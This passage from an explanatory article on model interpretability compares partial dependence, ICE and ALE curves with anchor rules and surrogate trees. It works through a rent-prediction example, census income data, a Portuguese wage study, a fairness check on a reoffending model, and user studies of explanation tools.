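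| ReasonX, depth 5 | 0.95 | 76% | 4.0 | 0.988 | 0.602 | 0.010 |

The surrogate's rules are longer but more precise, and they cover two to four times as many cases. The anchors averaged a precision of 0.93 against a required 0.95, so some must have missed the target.

The averages are over different sets of people, though, because anchors gave a rule for everyone, while ReasonX gave none when its tree disagreed with the model or was not confident enough. Those are likely to be the difficult cases, and leaving them out explains why ReasonX's average coverage rises with the required precision instead of falling as expected. It explains only part of ReasonX's advantage in coverage. Even if every unanswered case counted as zero, the depth-3 tree would have an average coverage of 0.49 at a required precision of 0.95, compared with 0.17 for anchors.

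Precision is harder to compare because the anchor software estimates it on altered inputs, while a surrogate tree's confidence in a leaf normally comes from the cases used to train or test the tree. The income data are also unbalanced, with 76 per cent of people earning 50,000 dollars or less, so broad rules for the majority can easily be precise. The 2018 experiments used balanced data.

The run times leave out preparation, which for ReasonX includes training the surrogate tree. An analyst explaining thousands of predictions would still save time because she trains the tree only once, but the comparison is incomplete for a single prediction. State and colleagues do not claim that their tool outperforms specialised methods. A surrogate tree seems the better choice for producing a broad, consistent set of rules for tabular data, if it agrees closely with the model. When the two disagree on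 a case, an analyst still needs a method that queries the model directly.

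## What the four tools reveal about the same model

PD, ICE and ALE curves and anchors all come from running the model on altered inputs, but each tool alters a different part of the input. In the table, n is the number of cases and K is the number of grid points. The last row gives the results for the rent model and the six flats.

| | PD curve | ICE curve | ALE curve | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
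| What the analyst varies | One feature, over its whole range | One feature, over its whole range | One feature, within a short interval | Every feature outside the rule |
| What she holds fixed | The other features of each case | The other features of one case | The other features of each case | The conditions in the rule |
| Source of the other values | Marginal distribution | The case itself | Conditional distribution, from cases in the same interval | A perturbation distribution she chooses |
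| Result | Average prediction | Prediction for one case | Running sum of average changes | Rule with a precision and a coverage |
| Scope | Whole data set | One case | Whole data set, read over short distances | Inputs that satisfy the rule |
| Model runs | K × n | K | 2n | Not known in advance |
| Six flats | Straight line, up 1,000 euros from 10 to 60 m² | Three straight lines, up 750, 1,000 and 1,250 euros | Line that bends upwards, up 1,050 euros | "Area above 20 m² and more than one room" gives at least 600 euros |

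PD and ALE curves describe the whole data set, whereas an anchor search explains one case and normally has to start again for the next.

### Changing one feature or holding a few

An ICE curve shows whether changing one feature alone would alter a prediction, while an anchor shows which features are enough to keep the prediction as it is. A feature can therefore matter for one and not for the other.

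Suppose the letting website also predicts whether a flat suits a couple. One model predicts yes if the flat is larger than 20 square metres or has more than one room. Another predicts yes only if both conditions are met. The two models make the same prediction for each of the six flats, because the two smallest flats fail both conditions and the other four meet both.

The flat of 50 square metres with three rooms meets both conditions. If either condition is enough, shrinking the flat to 10 square metres doesn't change the answer, because it still has three rooms. Reducing it to one room doesn't either, because it is still large. The answer becomes no only if both change. The table shows what each tool gives for the two models.

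| Tool | Either condition is enough | Both conditions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| ICE curve for area, flat of 50 m² | Always yes | No up to 20 m², yes above |
| PD curve for area, share of yes answers | 67% up to 20 m², 100% above | 0% up to 20 m², 67% above |
| ALE curve for area | Flat | Rises by 100 percentage points |
| Anchor, tested on mixed rows | "Area above 20 m²" or "more than one room" | "Area above 20 m² and more than one room" |

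The curves for the number of rooms follow the same pattern. If either condition is enough to produce the prediction, both ICE curves for this flat are constant. An analyst who saw only those curves would conclude that neither feature matters, even though the two together determine the prediction.

The anchor is correct here but easy to misread. Two rules are equally broad, and the software returns one of them, say "area above 20 square metres". The rule gives a sufficient condition for a yes, but a reader might think it is also necessary and wrongly conclude that a smaller flat with three rooms would get a no. The constant ICE curve shows that the prediction for this flat would stay the same if only its area changed.

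The ALE curve is horizontal because no real flat meets just one of the conditions. The flats between 20 and 40 square metres have two rooms, so the model predicts yes at both edges of the interval. Area would change the prediction only for a one-room flat, and the PD curve rises because it includes imaginary flats of that kind. A second-order ALE plot would also show the interaction, since going from 20 to 40 square metres changes the prediction for one room but not for two.

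### Where curves and rules coincide

An ICE curve varies one feature and holds the rest fixed, while an anchor places conditions on some features and lets the rest vary. If an anchor fixes the exact values of all features but one, its precision is the share of sampled values of the remaining feature at which the ICE curve stays in the category predicted for the original instance. Anchors usually have far fewer conditions than this, so many features vary at once.

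PD curves have a similar link to rules about a single feature. Let the model's output be 1 if the rent is at least 600 euros and 0 otherwise. The PD curve of this output for area is then:

| Area (m²) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flats rated expensive | 0 | 0 | 4/6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each value on the curve is the share of flats that would be expensive at that area. If the software tests rules on mixed rows, this share is also the precision of a rule that requires exactly that area. For a rule that allows a range, the precision is the average of the curve over the areas in that range. The rule "area above 20 square metres" therefore has a precision of (4/6 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 11/12, which the anchor search has to estimate by sampling.

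An analyst who has a feature's PD curve for the model's yes-or-no answer can read off every anchor with one condition on that feature. Anchors with two conditions require a two-feature PD surface, and with more than two, the anchor search is the only practical method.

### What rules and curves leave out

The anchor in the first table covers four real flats, with predicted rents from 600 to 1,500 euros. The cheapest is exactly at the limit and the most expensive is 900 euros above it, but the rule treats them alike. An ICE curve shows the margin by tracing how the prediction changes with area, so we can see that a three-room flat of 50 square metres would remain expensive until its area fell below 24 square metres.

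Rules can also hide the direction of an effect. One of the anchors that Ribeiro and colleagues found for their loan model predicts a good loan if the applicant's FICO score, a US credit score, is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between 5,400 and 10,000 dollars. The rule doesn't show whether the model would rate a smaller loan as safer or riskier. Its limits may also not reflect where the prediction changes, because they depend on how the analyst divided the feature into intervals. Another anchor predicts a bad loan for any score up to 649, so as printed, an applicant with a score of 649 and a loan of 8,000 dollars satisfies both rules.

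A curve shows the direction and size of a feature's effect but leaves out conditions that combine several features. The PD curve for rent reaches 600 euros, the threshold for an expensive flat, at 30 square metres. This limit is right only for two-room flats, since a one-room flat becomes expensive at 40 square metres and a three-room flat at 24.

A curve also has no stated range of validity. The PD curve doesn't show how many flats its limit of 30 square metres is right for. An ICE curve strictly applies only to cases that match in every feature except the one plotted, and with a dozen features, hardly any two cases do. An anchor's conditions show which cases it applies to, and it comes with a precision and a coverage, although both numbers depend on the perturbation distribution.

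### Curves and rules for the same census data

The early version of Apley's paper and *Anchors* both analyse census data on whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Apley trained boosted trees on 30,162 people from the 1994 data, with 12 features. Cross-validation selected 6,000 trees. The ALE plots show the effects of age, education and weekly working hours, and the interaction between age and hours, on a log-odds scale. The PD plots were nearly identical to the ALE plots, which suggests that extrapolation made little difference for these features.

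Because all the curves are in log-odds, a reader can compare the features directly. Education is coded from 1 for preschool to 16 for a doctorate, with 9 for high-school graduates and 13 for a bachelor's degree, and its curve shows how much each further level changes the log-odds. A rise of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which takes a person's probability from 10 per cent to 23, from 50 to 73, or from 90 to 96. Whether it takes someone past 50 per cent depends on the other 11 features, so the education curve alone is not enough to predict anyone's category.

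Ribeiro and colleagues' rules do predict categories. For their own boosted-tree model, they give these two examples:

- If a person has never married and has no capital gain or loss, the model predicts at most 50,000 dollars.
- If a person is married, works more than 45 hours a week and has the US as their country, it predicts more than 50,000 dollars.

A reader can apply either rule in seconds. The rules also draw attention to marital status, which Ribeiro and colleagues report appears in many of the anchors for high incomes. Apley's three curves are for numerical features, so they show nothing about marital status.

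Education can affect the model's predictions even though neither rule mentions it. Suppose 3 per cent of the altered inputs that satisfy the first rule have a doctorate or a professional degree. The model could predict a high income for all of them, and the rule would still have a precision of 0.97. An education curve could rise steeply at the top of the scale, where the rule fails.

Working hours appear in both analyses. The rule doesn't show whether 40 hours would also be enough for a married American. The ALE curve shows how the log-odds change between 40 and 50 hours, but it averages over everyone who works about that much, married or not. ICE curves for married Americans would show whether 40 hours is enough.

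The two models' training data also contain different shares of high earners, which affects rules more than curves. Ribeiro and colleagues balanced their data so that both income groups were equally large, whereas about three quarters of the people in the original data earned 50,000 dollars or less. Balancing triples everyone's odds of a high income, which adds about 1.1 to the log-odds. If both models were perfectly accurate, a person with a probability of 25 per cent in the original data would have 50 per cent in the balanced data. On the log-odds scale, the ICE curves would all move up by the same amount, and centred curves would not change. But the prediction for everyone between 25 and 50 per cent in the original data would switch from low income to high, so a rule for high incomes in the balanced model could easily fail in the other.

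### Checking a trend

PD and ALE plots are the natural starting point for checking whether a model behaves sensibly. Apley gives the example of a model in which the risk of a heart attack falls with age. The analyst needs to know about such a trend, because either the model is unreliable or someone has made a surprising discovery. An anchor would be a poor tool for this because it doesn't show trends.

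One curve is rarely enough. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* recommends adding ICE curves to a PD plot or drawing a separate PD curve for each group defined by a second feature. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, argues that even an ALE curve is hard to interpret alone when two features are strongly correlated, and that the analyst should plot both features together.

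ALE is more useful than PD for separating the effects of two correlated features. In *Consumption Stimulus with Digital Coupons*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a Beijing programme that offered discounts on restaurant deliveries. They estimated how much the coupons changed each person's spending, then drew ALE curves of that estimate. They preferred ALE to PD because wealthier people tend to live near more restaurants. The estimated response rose with wealth. As the number of nearby restaurants increased, the response first rose and then fell, a turning point that a linear model would have missed.

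### Partial dependence and ALE in a study of wages

*TWICE* (Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia, 2026) used both kinds of curve to study wages in Portugal. The researchers trained boosted trees on about 3.4 million yearly records from 750,000 workers at 96,000 firms. The model explained about half the variance in log hourly wages at firms left out of the training data, compared with about 41 per cent for the best linear model.

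In the PD plots, predicted wages stay flat or fall slightly as firms get larger, even though economists have long observed that larger firms pay more. Bakirov and colleagues conclude that large firms pay more because they employ more qualified workers and earn more revenue per worker, and that size itself adds little. Their ALE curve for revenue per worker rises throughout, though less steeply at the top. They take this as a sign that the firm-size curves fall slightly because of the variables they held fixed and the way size and productivity vary together, not because better firms pay less.

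The two curves show different features, so the contrast between them is little evidence of how PD and ALE differ. A direct check would compare both methods on firm size, but the ALE figure doesn't include it. The PD plots are also unusual because Bakirov and colleagues set most of the other features to their median or most common value instead of averaging over all workers. The result resembles an ICE curve for an imaginary typical worker, and it assigns the median revenue per worker even to the largest firms, where that value may be rare.

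Both sets of plots include age and tenure (the time a worker has spent at the firm), and the methods largely agree on these two features. Both show predicted wages dipping during the first months at a firm and then rising for a long time, so the dip is unlikely to be an artefact of extrapolation. Bakirov and colleagues think it reflects the many new workers on traineeships and temporary contracts with low pay. ALE cannot remove such an effect because it separates tenure only from the other features in the model, and the worker features they list do not include contract type.

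### Finding groups that the model treats differently

ICE plots show that a feature affects the prediction differently for some cases, and regional methods such as GADGET find conditions that separate those cases. Anchors can reveal differences too. For their model of reoffending, Ribeiro and colleagues found this rule for a prediction of rearrest: male, black, unmarried, one to five prior offences, and a crime that was not against property. They conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions, because race and gender are prominent in its anchors.

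An anchor rule that includes race is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that race changes anyone's prediction. An anchor can include a condition even if the case would get the same prediction without it. If the software samples whole rows, race may also be in the rule because it is correlated with something else the model uses.

To check, one can change only the race in each record and run the model again, which amounts to an ICE plot for a categorical feature. If any predictions change, the model uses race directly, which can show that it is unfair. If none change, the model may still be unfair because other features may act as a substitute for race.

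### Explaining a decision to the person affected

A loan applicant has a credit score of 640, and the model predicts a bad loan. She can infer from the anchor "score of at most 649" that asking for a smaller loan would probably not have helped. She can't infer what score she needs, because a score of 650 only takes her outside the rule, where the prediction could be good or bad.

The applicant's ICE curve for credit score shows the score at which her predicted risk would fall below the lender's limit if her other features stayed the same. If the curve never falls below the limit, the analyst can draw curves for her other features. All of them may stay above the limit even if changing two features together would be enough, so the next step is to try pairs. The applicant should also know that lowering the prediction does not necessarily lower her risk of default.

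The anchor may be the better explanation for someone who has to defend the decision, because it is short and shows that other applicants with low scores would nearly always get the same result. The curve is more useful to someone who wants a different decision next time.

### Debugging

Anchors are the natural choice for models of text and images. Ribeiro and colleagues used them to explain how a model that labels parts of speech handles the word "play". The model labels it a noun after a determiner, such as "a", and a verb after a pronoun, such as "I". Both rules match English grammar in most sentences. A tester could also use them to look for mistakes, for example by trying "Her play opened yesterday", where "play" is a noun but some labelling schemes count "her" as a pronoun.

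A suspiciously short rule, such as the single word "What" for the answer "dog", is another warning sign.

For tabular data, ICE curves are better at exposing odd behaviour within a category. If "expensive" means above 600 euros, a flat's predicted rent could fall sharply between 40 and 50 square metres yet stay above 600, and no anchor for "expensive" would show the drop. A PD curve could also hide it if only a few flats were affected.

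### How people read the plots

For anchors, researchers have measured how well students can predict a model's output after seeing the rules. The evidence on curves is less direct. The 2023 survey *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes an interactive PD tool for AI experts. The tool's developers reported that extended use led to better models and made them easier to explain to others on the project. The survey mentions no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from the extra time spent on the models.

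*FINCH* (2025) tested a tool that shows how several features interact around one case. The user selects a subset of similar cases and adds features to it step by step. All the participants were very experienced with machine learning, and all but one knew PD plots well. They quickly understood subsets based on one feature, but some needed help with subsets based on more features. The display of uncertainty caused some initial confusion, and one participant thought it referred to the uncertainty of the model's prediction.

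Every participant struggled with the display of interaction effects, and only three eventually felt that they understood it. The study tested one new design, so the result may not apply to PD surfaces or second-order ALE plots. But those plots show the same kind of quantity, so an analyst who presents one to people with less experience should probably put a few worked predictions next to it.
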